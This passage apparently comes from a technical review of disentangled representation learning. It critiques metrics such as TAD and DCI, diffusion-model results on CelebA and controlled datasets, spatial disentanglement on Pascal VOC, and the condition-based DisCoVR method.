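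Uppal and colleagues measured disentanglement on CelebA with the total AUROC difference (TAD). For each attribute, such as "smiling", TAD takes the AUROC of the latent dimension that detects it best and subtracts the AUROC of the next best dimension. It then adds up these gaps over the attributes that the code captures. They report a TAD of 0.378, compared with 0.305 for DisDiff, 0.299 for InfoDiffusion, another diffusion model, and 0.088 for beta-VAE.

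The improvement is larger than the variation between runs, but the score is still low. A single attribute would add 0.5 to it if one dimension detected that attribute perfectly (an AUC of 1) and the other dimensions did no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.5). Like MIG, TAD measures compactness, so it doesn't fall when the same dimension detects several attributes.

The same model led on CelebA but did less well on controlled datasets. Its DCI disentanglement scores were 0.621 on 3D Shapes and 0.253 on MPI3D, close to those of the two older VAEs in the comparison. DisDiff, which it beat on CelebA, scored higher on both datasets in the earlier table of newer methods. Those figures come from different papers, so small differences mean little, but the reversal raises doubts about whether TAD and DCI measure the same thing.

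The noise mechanism that Rolínek and colleagues described also can't operate in this model, because Uppal and colleagues give every latent dimension the same noise level. Any alignment between the latent code and the factors must have another cause, perhaps the architecture.

The sharp edited faces in the paper are also weak evidence of disentanglement. When a code has lost the details of a face, the diffusion model fills in plausible ones, so a clean change of age in the picture doesn't show that the code represents age separately from everything else visible.

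"Disentanglement" can also mean dividing an image into objects, which is called *spatial disentanglement*. Rasal and colleagues tested this on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, but they scored the separation of factors only on 3D Shapes, Cars3D and MPI3D-toy. Their model starts from the features of DINO, a network already trained on photographs without labels.

The improvement on Pascal VOC was small. Their method scored 49.1% on the average overlap between each annotated object and its best-matching region, compared with 47.2% for the closest earlier method. On a second metric, which measures whether pixels belonging to the same object are grouped together, their method scored 17.6, that earlier method 15.9, and an older method called DINOSAUR 24.6. A model could score well on both metrics by outlining a dog perfectly and still mix its pose, colour and lighting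 in one code. Similarly, the good linear probe results on CelebA show that a pretrained network contains the attributes but not that it separates them.

A more modest goal avoids some of these problems. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every sample has one known condition, such as the patient or the experimental treatment. Its method, DisCoVR, learns one code $z$ for what all conditions share and another code $w$ for what depends on the condition. It reconstructs the data once from $z$ alone, so that $z$ has to stay informative, and once from both codes. A small classifier is trained to predict the condition from the first reconstruction, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

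The paper reports stronger separation than earlier methods on synthetic data, images and measurements of gene activity in single cells. Because the condition is recorded, a researcher can check whether $z$ reveals it, even when nothing else about an image is known. The check doesn't show whether the factors inside $z$ are separate from each other. A small classifier might also miss information that a larger one would find.

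The method assumes that the shared code is independent of the condition, which can fail outside an experiment. If one hospital treats older patients than another, age helps predict which hospital an image came from. Slavutsky and colleagues' objective then pushes age out of the shared code, even though age affects images from both hospitals.

### Three explanations for a low score

A low score on photographs can mean that the method failed, that the images have no agreed factors, or that the measurement is too weak to show what the code contains.

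The evidence against a method is strongest when the factor is clearly visible and has a reliable label. A network trained with labels can check both conditions, as one did in the light tunnel. On VoxCelebOne, SSM-SKD could not rebuild the faces, and its blurred reconstructions suggest that the method failed, even without labels to check against. A better decoder might recover some of the detail, but not information that the code has lost.

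Training a large supervised network to predict the turntable angles in Coil100 would also be a useful test. If it could not predict the angle for a new object, the problem would be the label rather than the transferred code. If it could, Dapueto and colleagues' explanation that sprites contain no depth would be more convincing.

For labels that people assign, the equivalent test is whether two people agree. The comparison with human labels on VoxCelebOne reports GPT-4o's accuracy but not how often human labellers agreed with each other. The researchers suggest that the low figures for lighting and shirt colour are due to ambiguity, which would affect people too. If two people agreed on shirt colour in only 65% of images, GPT-4o's 63% would be about as accurate as labels could get, and no code could be expected to match the labels closely. If they agreed in 95%, most of the errors would be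 GPT-4o's.

Controlled datasets can show how much a weak measurement distorts the result. A researcher could give 3D Shapes the same faults as CelebA by hiding the labels for three of its six factors, reducing the other three to yes-or-no labels, selecting images so that the factors are correlated, and adding labelling errors. Scoring the same trained models with the full and the damaged labels would show which conclusions still hold. The GPT-4o test was a partial version of this, and it suggests that rankings change less than scores. Repeating it with TAD could also show why Uppal and colleagues' model leads on CelebA but not on the controlled datasets.
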